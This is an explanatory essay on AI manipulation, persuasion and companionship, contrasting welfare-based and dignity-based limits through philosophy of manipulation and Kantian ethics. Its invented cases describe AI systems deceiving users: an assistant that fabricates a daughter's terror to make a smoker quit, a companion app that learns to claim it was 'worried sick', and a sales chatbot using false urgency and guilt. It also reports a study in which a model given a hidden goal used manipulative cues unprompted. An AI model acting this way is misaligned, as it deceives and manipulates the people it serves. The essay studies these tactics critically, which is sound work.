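# Dignity-Based and Welfare-Based Limits on AI Persuasion and Companionship

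## What is the difference between protecting people's welfare and respecting their dignity?

Conversational AI systems change what people believe, do and feel, through activities such as giving advice, arguing and keeping people company. Laws and developers' own rules restrict some of this influence, and they can do so on grounds of welfare or dignity. A welfare-based limit forbids an influence because it makes people worse off. A dignity-based limit forbids an influence because of how it treats a person, even if that person benefits. Either ground would justify forbidding a chatbot from swindling someone, so the distinction matters mainly when the influence helps the person.

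Two invented cases show the difficulty. In one, a woman who has smoked for twenty years tells an AI assistant that she wants to quit and that her young daughter has asked her to stop. The assistant replies that the girl must be lying awake at night, terrified that her mother will die. It has no grounds for saying this, and the daughter was in fact only a little worried, and only briefly. The woman feels terrible and quits for good. Years later she is healthy and glad that she quit.

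In the other case, a widower who lives alone spends his evenings talking to an AI companion, a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. When he returns from a weekend away, the companion tells him that it missed him. He knows the companion is a computer program, but he has never thought hard about whether a program can miss anyone. The remark pleases him. The companion makes more remarks like it, and his mood improves over the following weeks.

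### Welfare

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A gift to charity may therefore be morally good without being good for the giver, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry points out, and a life can go badly for someone whom everybody admires. Most people would count health and good spirits as part of welfare, but it includes more than those.

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in the satisfaction of a person's desires or preferences. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life go better, and that their value is not just the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

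The choice of theory makes little difference for the smoker. She has less pain ahead of her and has what she wanted, and most objective lists would include health. The choice matters much more for the widower. A hedonist would conclude from his mood that he is better off. A desire theorist would need to know whether he wants to feel missed or wants someone to actually miss him. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good would ask whether he has gained a friend or only the feeling of having one.

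The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same issue in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives, without their knowing they were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from activities they believe matter for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine may be a useful habit of mind rather than a guide to what is good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly. For AI companions, this means that a measured improvement in mood is evidence of a gain in welfare, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on a philosophical question that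 measurement cannot settle.

### Dignity and autonomy

"Dignity" here means human dignity rather than composure, integrity or high rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry uses that label for an unearned worth or status that all human beings share equally. Having dignity in this sense means having a worth that others must respect, no matter how much good could come of ignoring it.

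The best-known account of that worth comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he wrote that anything with a value can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas what has dignity is above all value and has no equivalent. The difference between the two kinds of limit stems from this distinction. Gains and losses in welfare can be weighed against each other. Ten more years of life outweigh an evening of guilt, so anyone who cares only about the smoker's welfare should make that trade on her behalf. Her dignity is not part of that calculation, but restricts what others may do to her when they try to improve her welfare.

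Writers disagree about what gives people this worth. Some point to membership of the human species, others to the capacity to feel, and others to creation in the image of God. The most common answer, and Kant's, is autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own reasons and values. "Autonomy" can also mean the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two kinds of conditions that theories of autonomy commonly impose. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on be in some sense their own, for instance because the person would endorse them on reflection.

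One of that entry's examples is addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general, though some cannot control this one habit. The assistant's exaggeration distorts the smoker's thinking for an evening, but it also frees her from a craving she had been unable to control for years. Someone who regards autonomy as a good to increase might well approve. But if her autonomy calls for respect during the conversation itself, there is an objection that later gains in self-control do not answer, and only that objection supports a dignity-based limit.

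The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry raises the possibility that being respected is itself part of a person's good. If so, nobody could tell whether the smoker is better off just by checking her lungs. The distinction between welfare and dignity would be less clear, but it would remain, because disrespect would count as a loss of welfare that a large enough gain in health could outweigh.

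### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The assistant could instead have used rational persuasion, which is influence by honest information and arguments that the person can assess. It could have told the smoker the real risks of smoking, explained which treatments work and reminded her of what her daughter actually asked. If her health insurer threatened to cancel her policy unless she quit, that would be coercion. She may still reason well, but the threat makes continuing to smoke a much worse option.

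Manipulation, unlike either of these, works by trickery, pressure or interference with a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz contrasted it with coercion, saying that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The smoker could still have lit a cigarette that night without any added penalty. But the assistant had distorted what she believed about her daughter, and therefore how guilty she thought she should feel.

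Emotion alone does not make an influence manipulative. If the daughter really had been lying awake, simply telling her mother so would have upset her just as much, and it would have been a reason to quit. Influence without argument isn't always manipulative either. People dress up for job interviews, which tells an employer very little about how they usually look, and nobody objects. The widower's companion is harder to classify. It isn't arguing for anything, and whether "I missed you" deceives him, pressures him to come back or simply pleases him depends on details that the case doesn't specify.

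### Paternalism and pro tanto wrongs

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism breaks the idea into three conditions. One party, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing something (or failing to do it) if:

- the act interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does it without Y's consent; and
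- X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

Lying is among the entry's clear examples of interference, so the smoker case counts as paternalism if the people who designed the assistant to lie cared only about her good. The widower case may not count, because a company that charges him a monthly fee has its own reason to want him back each evening, and a mixed motive fails the third condition. But the entry raises the possibility that "only because" is too strict. Paternalism and manipulation therefore overlap, but either can occur without the other. A seat-belt law is paternalistic but relies on open coercion, and a salesman who plays on a customer's fears to earn a commission is manipulative but not paternalistic.

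Limits on AI can be paternalistic too. Suppose a legislature forbids AI companions to tell users that they miss them, on the ground that such talk is bad for lonely people. The law binds the company, but its purpose is to protect someone like a lonely widower from something he enjoys. Philosophers would call this impure paternalism, which also restricts people other than those it protects, as when a state stops firms from making cigarettes for the sake of smokers. If the legislature acts on grounds of dignity instead, it avoids the charge of paternalism but can be accused of legal moralism, the view that the law may prohibit conduct because it is wrong or degrading, even if it harms nobody. The standard example is a ban on bar-room contests in which customers throw a person with dwarfism, who wears a helmet and is paid. That person may want the work, just as the widower may want his companion,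 so a defender of dignity-based limits has to explain why their wishes do not settle the matter.

How strict such a limit should be depends on whether crossing it is an absolute wrong, which nothing can justify, or a pro tanto wrong, which there is always a reason against but which stronger reasons can outweigh. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* entry, you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. If the rescue has a weight of 100 and the promise has a weight of 25, you should save the child, but the promise keeps its weight, so you should do both if you can. By contrast, a promise that someone forced out of you may give you no reason to act, because the threat stopped it from counting at all.

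Few philosophers think that manipulation is absolutely wrong, since that would forbid an interrogator from manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The view that it is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed, has more appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have done the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest way. Similarly, even if the lie to the smoker was worth telling, the developers had a reason to look for something true that would have worked as well. Someone who thinks that the benefit cancels the wrong altogether will see no such reason. Kant's talk of a worth without equivalent seems to call for an outright ban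 that no benefit could lift. A dignity-based limit can take this absolute form or the milder pro tanto one.

### Where the two kinds of limit part

Crossing the two questions, whether an influence respects the person and whether it benefits them, gives four possibilities.

| | The person ends up better off | The person ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Respectful** | An assistant gives a smoker accurate figures and a list of treatments. She thinks it over and quits. | An assistant lays out an honest case for leaving a secure job to open a bakery. The user finds it convincing, and the bakery fails. |
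| **Not respectful** | An assistant exaggerates a daughter's distress, and her mother quits smoking. | A shopping assistant invents a deadline to rush a user into a loan that he cannot repay. |

Welfare-based and dignity-based limits both allow the accurate figures and forbid the invented deadline. They disagree about the exaggerated distress, because a purely welfare-based limit does not rule out beneficial manipulation, which leaves the manipulated person better off. They can also disagree about the bakery. Rules have to work in advance, so no sensible rule would forbid good advice because of one piece of bad luck. But if people who have this conversation usually ended up poorer and unhappier, a welfare-based limit would require the assistant to keep sound arguments from adults who had asked for them. Respect for the user's dignity counts against such a rule as well as permitting the honest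 conversation, because withholding information that a person has a right to have is another of the clear cases of interference in the paternalism entry.

The widower's case does not fit neatly into any cell, because its column depends on which theory of welfare is true and its row depends on whether the companion deceives him.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a reason to think that manipulation rarely benefits its target. Manipulators put their own choices in place of the choices of people who probably know more about their own lives, so even someone who cares only about welfare should be prepared to call manipulation wrong. This brings the welfare and dignity views closer in practice, but the argument is weaker when the manipulator does know better. In the smoker's case, the assistant was right about what was good for her, yet most people still feel that it did something wrong. Philosophers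 have offered few if any defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target.

Three schools of moral philosophy explain or resist that feeling in different ways. Kantians start from persons as rational agents who set their own ends, and hold that the dignity of such agents limits what anyone may do to them, even for their benefit. Natural law theorists, whose tradition runs from Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century to the contemporary legal philosopher John Finnis, start from basic goods, which are things worth pursuing for their own sake, such as knowledge or friendship. Finnis is therefore an objective list theorist about welfare, but natural law theorists ask which choices are consistent with respect for every basic good, rather than how to produce as much of those goods as possible. Consequentialists judge an act, or a rule, by how good its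 results are. The best-known consequentialists, the act-utilitarians, count only welfare and hold that the right act is the one that produces the most of it overall. Others also count autonomy as a good, so they can say that the smoker lost some autonomy that evening but later regained far more than she lost.

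## What makes an influence manipulative, and can a machine manipulate?

A rule against beneficial manipulation needs a way to recognise manipulation without relying on whether anyone was harmed. The smoker's assistant is an easy case because it made something up, but much of what a chatbot can do to persuade people is less blatant. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is and whether a manipulator must have a mind.

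### What manipulation might be

The definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason covers very little of what people ordinarily call manipulation. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked the way people imagine, because the viewer would want a Coke without having noticed the message or thought about it. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal. Extending the definition to any non-rational influence makes it too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation points out that graphic pictures of what smoking does to people would then count, even though they seem fair. If some emotional appeals are rational, the definition doesn't tell us which ones, so we still have to work out which are manipulative.

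Influence can also seem manipulative when the people influenced reason well. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) use a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she does not care about the environment herself. She seems to have manipulated her voters, yet they reasoned well. A chatbot instructed to argue for one side is in a similar position. Its arguments may all be sound, but it gives them because it was told to.

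Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues against them with a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She clearly sees what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels.

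Klenk's other argument, which does not rely on intuitions about cases, is that if manipulation has to be hidden, it ends as soon as the target notices it. A car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would stop manipulating once the customer noticed, even if he kept doing exactly the same thing. The obvious remedy would be to teach customers to notice rather than to restrain salesmen. Defenders could reply that manipulation only requires an attempt to hide the influence, but Klenk notes that Susser et al. rule this out by requiring success. The hidden-influence view would also make disclosure a complete remedy for manipulation by AI companions. Once users understood how a companion's remarks influenced them, the remarks would no longer count as manipulation, even if they remained just as effective.

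The idea remains popular with people who study chatbots. For instance, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats manipulation as covertly optimising for a goal that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

A third approach treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that a manipulator adjusts, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. We should most want what we think we have most reason to do. Our emotions should fit the facts and draw our attention to what matters. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals. Lying counts, and so does a charity's silence about how much of each donation goes on overheads. It is also manipulative to remind an anxious partner of possible layoffs at her firm in order to get your way about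 the holidays. Describing starving children vividly does not count if the aim is to make the listener as sad as the speaker thinks the facts warrant.

Noggle defines the ideals by what the influencer believes. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, and by the same logic someone who sincerely spreads a foolish fear is not manipulating, though he may deserve other criticism. Claudia Mills gave a similar account, in which the manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill added that the target's lapse must be of a kind that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against her self-interest. The word "typically" matters because the condition would otherwise nearly rule out beneficial manipulation. The lie to the smoker can still count as manipulation, since exaggerated guilt is usually bad for people even if it was good for her.

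Trickery accounts do not easily explain nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. If a friend will sulk for a week unless you lend him your car, you may have a decent reason to lend it without believing anything false. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King started from such cases in a 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. They used "manipulation" for influence that falls between persuasion and coercion. But pressure does not explain every case either. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys Othello by planting false clues that his wife is unfaithful, without needing to pressure him.

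Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" would cover both kinds of case without explaining why they belong together. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to explain this by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or emotion. Pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, as when a worn-out parent buys the phone he had decided not to buy. The sulking friend is a problem for this account too, because you might lend the car after correctly judging that refusing isn't worth a week of sulking, and then you have made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise identifies the link between pressure and akrasia as the claim people still need to be convinced of.

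In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) argues that the search for a definition has failed and should stop. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which we apply based on several features, none of them necessary. These include exploiting someone's weaknesses, getting inside their head, lacking transparency and having effects the person does not want. The more of these features an influence has, the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. The concept has no sharp border, and Cohen counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go smoothly.

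That may be right about the word, but anyone who writes a rule still has to decide which influences it covers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, argues that an approximate definition is good enough for this purpose. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers one: influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition is workable, but because it includes respect, anyone who adopts it has partly accepted a dignity-based limit before giving an argument for one.

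### Five tactics from one chatbot

The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a gym manager writes a sales script for the gym's chatbot, and a man who is unsure about joining, but would benefit from it, asks the chatbot for advice. A welfare-based limit gives no reason to forbid any of the following tactics in his case, so the case for forbidding them depends on whether they are manipulative and whether manipulation matters in itself. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and some are debatable.

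| Tactic | Non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Induced mistake | Cluster concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flattery:** it praises his athletic build, which he does not have | Yes | Yes, unless he sees through it | Yes | No | Yes | Fairly clear case |
| **False urgency:** it says the price rises at midnight, which is untrue | Partly, since haste cuts his thinking short | Yes, unless he sees through it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clear case |
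| **Guilt:** it says his children deserve a fitter father | Yes | No | Only if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Only if the guilt is excessive or he joins against his own judgement | Fairly clear case |
| **One-sided facts:** it lists true benefits and omits how many members give up | No | Yes, unless he spots the gap | Yes | No | Yes | Borderline |
| **Warm tone:** it is friendly and patient throughout | Yes | Only if he cannot easily notice its effect | Only if it fakes a friendship | No | Only if it misleads him | Weak case |

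False urgency is the only one of these tactics that is manipulative, at least in part, on every account. The remark about his children is made openly, so it is not hidden influence, but it is a clear case of pressure. The one-sided facts are hidden influence but not pressure. They are also the hardest tactic to regulate, because every answer leaves something out. On Noggle's 1996 account, the test is whether the manager thought the missing fact was relevant, and nobody can tell that from the transcript.

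Researchers who measure manipulation have to make these choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency, but not flattery, warmth or selective facts. Everyone in the study received one-sided information. Even the control group, which served as the baseline for measuring the chatbot's influence, read cards slanted towards one option. Someone who holds a trickery account could object that the control group had been manipulated too.

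Barnhill's practical suggestion for getting around the disagreement is to identify the particular feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative and ask whether that feature is objectionable. A rule could then forbid invented deadlines without deciding what they have in common with guilt trips. This works well for known tactics but less well for systems that can come up with new ones.

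### When nobody planned it

Suppose a company trains a companion app to increase the time users spend with it. The software tests many versions of each message and sends more of the ones that bring people back. After a few months, it is telling anyone who has been away for a day that it was worried sick about them. A friend who said this without having worried, just to get more visits, would be manipulative. But while the gym's manager wrote his script, nobody wrote the app's message, and perhaps nobody at the company has ever read it.

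The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows that manipulative tactics can appear without anyone asking for them. In one condition, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. They did not tell it to use manipulative cues, but 8.8 per cent of its responses about public policy contained at least one, as judged by another language model. When they explicitly told it to use such cues, the figure was 30.3 per cent. Human intention still played a part in the first condition, because the researchers chose the goal, but they did not choose the appeals to fear and guilt.

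On one view, manipulation needs no intention, so a companion app could manipulate its users even if it has none. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously aim to make them feel that way. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the victim. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's beliefs would be no less manipulated. In Klenk's view, a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can bring about such an injustice without having any intentions.

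If this is correct, the company has to fix the messages whatever anybody meant, just as a manufacturer has to fix a defective product. How much blame it deserves is a separate question. The drawback is that "manipulation" loses its usual force as an accusation. Jongepier and Klenk quote an odd-sounding apology, invented by the philosopher Marcia Baron, from someone who is sorry for having manipulated a person without meaning to or realising it. The company would owe its users the same apology.

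Noggle's 1996 account gives the opposite answer, because on that account manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray. The app has no such intention, if it has intentions at all, so it can only be a tool for people who manipulate. The company manipulates if its staff meant to mislead users. Staff who honestly thought the worried messages were good and appropriate would be innocent of manipulation, though they might still be negligent. This gives executives a reason not to read what the system sends, since they can hardly intend messages they have never read. Noggle thought other people's intentions were so hard to establish that guilt would discourage manipulation better than punishment does. Relying on guilt may be sensible among friends and couples, but it is of little use to a regulator.

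Some philosophers take a position in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors hold that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, while Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. This fits the way people talk, but it doesn't settle the company's responsibility. If manipulation is wrong because of the manipulator's attitude, the looser kind may lack what makes it wrong, but the missing attitude matters little if the wrong lies in what happens to the user's thinking. Lawmakers who banned manipulation would have to specify which kind the ban covered.

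The last answer comes from Klenk, who defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone manipulates you if two conditions hold:

- they aim to get you to do, think or feel something by some method; and
- they disregard whether that method reveals to you whatever reasons you may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk later compared this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who tries to say something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator similarly picks a method because it works, and would have picked it even if it had given you no reasons, but he need not want you to reason badly.

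This gives a test we can apply to designers. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users notifications called "Mindful Moments". These are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them whether or not they gave users insight into why mindfulness is worthwhile, perhaps because notifications keep people using the app. They are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they remind people of reasons they actually have. The company with the worried companion fails the test because it set up a process that selects messages only by how much time users spend. Showing that a company fails doesn't require proof of malice, and its training objective and internal tests would be good evidence.

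Klenk also raised the possibility that machines can hardly avoid manipulating, because most AI systems could not grasp causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. That claim was about the technology of 2021 and is a poor guide to current language models, which can set out and criticise reasons at length. What the training rewards now matters more, because a system that can identify which considerations should move a user may still send the message that gets the most clicks.

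On this account, beneficial influence can be manipulative even when the intentions are good or the arguments are true. The developers who made the assistant lie to the smoker may have cared a great deal about her reasons for quitting, but the lie did not show her those reasons. Klenk says the same of well-meaning policymakers who steer people's choices without trying to improve their understanding. A system that gives facts only because they persuade, and would switch to fiction if fiction worked better, is like the politician who did not care about the environment.

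Critics may well find this account too broad, since it covers much ordinary selling and parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining. Klenk accepts that, but replies that manipulation in his sense is often permissible. On this view, showing that an app is manipulative does not show that it does anything wrong. Jongepier and Klenk add that it is unclear whether carelessness counts as manipulation when nobody has a duty of care towards the person influenced. A companion that invites people to confide in it seems more likely to involve such a duty than an advertisement on a bus.

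Whether the widower has been manipulated and whether the company has acted manipulatively are separate questions, as Klenk's own distinction between manipulated and manipulative behaviour implies, so one definition need not answer both. A test of what the messages do to users' thinking suits the first, and the carelessness test suits the second. Requiring an intention to mislead is the least useful option for regulating systems like the companion app, because it excuses the company when its system found the tactic by itself.

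### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

AI developers have their own vocabulary for this problem. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome harm, which comes from the result of persuasion, from process harm, which comes from the way the persuasion works. Process harm occurs when persuasion exploits biases or misrepresents information and so damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. The paper defines output as manipulative if it is likely to change people's minds or behaviour by such means, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition does not mention intent.

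Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm but not process harm. For example, an AI might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. In the previous section's cases, the user whose bakery failed after honest advice suffered only outcome harm, while the smoker who quit suffered only process harm.

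El-Sayed and colleagues are more cautious about warmth and rapport, which they say carry some inherent risk of process harm because friendly talk can suggest feelings that, in their view, AI systems do not have. The risk exists even when the talk leads to nothing bad. The widower's companion, which says it missed him, is an obvious example.

Outcome harm roughly corresponds to welfare-based limits, and process harm to dignity-based ones. The smoker's case, for example, falls under a rule against process harm but not under one against outcome harm. But "harm" is a welfare term, and calling the damage to her autonomy a harm makes it easier to weigh that damage against her later health, which a dignity-based limit is meant to guard against. The paper also calls manipulation a pro tanto wrong, which is closer to the language of dignity.

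The reasons for limiting manipulative processes also don't have to involve dignity. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers pay more attention to process, and several of their arguments are practical. Outcomes are hard to predict. For example, advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Processes are easier to examine, and people agree more readily that manipulative ones are bad. El-Sayed and colleagues also argue that manipulation tends to cause bad outcomes, because people choose worse when someone interferes with their judgement. That last argument is about welfare, so a developer could ban guilt trips as a convenient way to prevent harm, without caring about dignity.

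The 2026 study revises the scheme in two ways. First, Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier paper, now describe manipulation as *deliberately* bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, which seems to restore the intent that the earlier definition left out. Second, they measure process harm and outcome harm separately. They estimate process harm by the share of responses that contain a manipulative cue, regardless of intent, and use shifts in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

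The results give little support to the idea that policing the process reliably prevents bad outcomes. On public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did, but telling it to use manipulative cues made no significant difference to its success, even though it then used them more than three times as often. In the finance and health tasks, the instruction did increase some effects. Overall, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict success.

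This is only indirect evidence about welfare. The funds and food supplements in the study were fictitious, a changed mind is not in itself a harm, and a single conversation is weak evidence about the effects of months with a companion. Still, anyone who wants to forbid manipulative cues purely as a proxy for harm needs better evidence that the cues are associated with harm. Someone who objects to the cues as a way of treating people does not need that evidence, but must argue that such treatment is wrong even when it does no damage.

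## Why do Kantians object to manipulation that helps the person manipulated?

Kant and the philosophers who follow him give the most developed explanation of why beneficial manipulation is wrong. They would say that the people who built the smoker's assistant used her mind as a tool to get her to quit. On their view, nobody may do that to a person without her agreement, even if it improves her health.

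### The formula of humanity

In the 1785 book that contains his account of dignity, Kant gave several versions of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. One of them, the formula of humanity, requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". "Humanity" here means what distinguishes people from other animals. In *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020), Kleingeld describes it as the capacity to act on rational principles and to set goals independently of inclination.

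The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time without doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of customers and waiters, who use each other to get meals and tips. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. An honest borrower also uses the lender, but that lender knows what the arrangement is and has accepted it. Kant says the deceived lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing.

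Kantians often invoke the formula against sacrificing one person for others. They would forbid a surgeon to kill an unwilling patient for his organs, even if this might save five lives. Beneficial manipulation is a less familiar case, because the person used is also the person who gains. It isn't obvious that the developers *used* the smoker. Kleingeld thinks that a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger does not use the jogger, since saving the jogger is the whole aim. But the rescue doesn't require the jogger to do anything, whereas the developers' plan depended on the smoker believing a story, feeling guilty and making a decision. Even if that doesn't count as use, Kant could still object, because he thought we could fail to treat people as ends without using them, for instance by showing contempt for them. He also applied the formula to how people treat themselves, so it could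 bear on the users of AI companions as well as on the companies.

### Could she have agreed to it?

Kant's remark about the lender suggests a test, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill developed. You use someone merely as a means if they cannot consent to what you are doing, and they can consent only if they could have stopped you by refusing. Suppose a repairer lies about what is wrong with a customer's refrigerator and gets her to authorise an expensive repair. She has agreed to the repair, but she had no chance to refuse being lied to. Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian, makes a similar point about the false promise. If the lender sees through it, he can no longer accept it as a promise, though he might pretend to. Korsgaard's test is whether the other person could agree at all, not whether they would.

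The smoker's case goes like this:

1. The developers want her to quit. Their method is to have the assistant tell her, falsely, that her daughter lies awake in terror.
2. The method works only if she thinks the assistant has some basis for saying so.
3. She can reject the conclusion by lighting another cigarette. She cannot refuse the lie, because she doesn't know that there is one.
4. If the assistant had first explained that it was going to exaggerate her daughter's fear so that guilt would make her quit, she would not have believed the story, and the method would have failed.

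The plan therefore makes her agreement impossible. Her being glad years later that she quit does not change this, because she still had no say in how she was brought to quit. An honest assistant could have told her beforehand that it hoped to persuade her with the death rates, and they would have been just as persuasive.

But the test also condemns lies that few people mind. If your sister-in-law can't keep secrets, you may have to deceive her to keep your spouse's birthday party a surprise. In a case from Derek Parfit, you save a witness's life by telling her a lie that she passes on to the criminal who would otherwise kill her. She is a poor liar, so the plan would fail if she knew about it. Neither woman can consent to the deception. *Respectful Lying* (2016) goes further and argues, against Korsgaard and O'Neill, that some lies to innocent and competent people respect their autonomy.

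Both women can share the deceiver's goal, and the entry on using persons suggests that this may be why the lies seem innocent. That is awkward for Kantians, because the smoker shared the goal as well. Kant's lender could hardly want to lose his money, given his other plans, but the smoker had told the assistant that she wanted to quit. A Kantian can reply that the witness would have died without the lie, whereas the assistant could have tried the truth. This is a good reply about how much justification there was for each lie, but it does not show that the witness could have consented and the smoker could not.

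Kleingeld avoids some of these problems by reading Kant as concerned with actual consent and with the reasoning of the person who does the using. On this reading, you use people merely as means if you use them without requiring, as a matter of moral principle, their genuine consent to being used in that way. Consent obtained by deceit or manipulation is not genuine. Kleingeld's example is a genocidal dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a convinced utilitarian, agrees because of the benefit to humanity. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, just as she uses the others, because she would have gone ahead without his consent.

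A company can therefore fail Kleingeld's condition even when its software finds manipulative tactics by itself. Nobody at the companion company planned the messages about being worried sick. But the company uses its customers to earn money, and if it never made this depend on their agreeing to how it keeps them coming back, it fails the condition whatever tactics the software found. Some customers might have agreed if asked, and a smoker might even ask an assistant in advance to frighten her, but a company that would have gone ahead without their agreement still fails.

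Requiring actual consent has its own odd results. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined someone who stands in another person's shadow to keep the light out of her eyes. She uses that person without consent, but hardly anyone would object.

### Reasons as levers

The consent test shows that the smoker had no say, but it does not fully explain why that is insulting. The philosopher Claudia Mills came closer in a 1995 paper, where she wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one, or better. The smoker's daughter had asked her to stop, which was a good reason to quit, but the assistant passed over it and used a false reason that had a stronger effect on her.

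On its own, though, this might only describe a bad attitude. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool and would treat her in whatever way suited him, but who simply pays for his coffee and leaves. His attitude is ugly, but he doesn't seem to wrong her. Likewise, a developer might care about health statistics only because they change behaviour, and still give users only accurate ones. If that developer wrongs nobody, the complaint against the smoker's assistant has to be about what the manipulation did to her, not only about the attitude behind it.

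Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulation works through a person's reason, not around it as many people assume. When someone manipulates us, our practical agency (our capacity to act for reasons) is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation quotes him. The manipulator interferes with our efforts to respond to the reasons we have, so that we either fail to do what we should or do it for the wrong reason.

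The smoker did the right thing for the wrong reason. Slipping a drug into her coffee to end the craving would have bypassed her judgement, whereas the developers' lie relied on it. A mother who believes that her child is terrified ought to take that very seriously, and she did. If she had loved her daughter less or thought less carefully about her duties, the lie might have failed. Renzo sees manipulation as such a clear breach of the formula of humanity because the manipulator exploits the very capacity that Kant tells us to respect.

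This clearly applies to a swindler, who uses the victim's reasoning for the swindler's purposes, but the smoker's developers used her reasoning for her own purposes. Renzo answers that a paternalistic manipulator makes your happiness his end but does not treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your own ends. "I am still imposing my end on you", he writes, and here that end is making sure you reach your goal.

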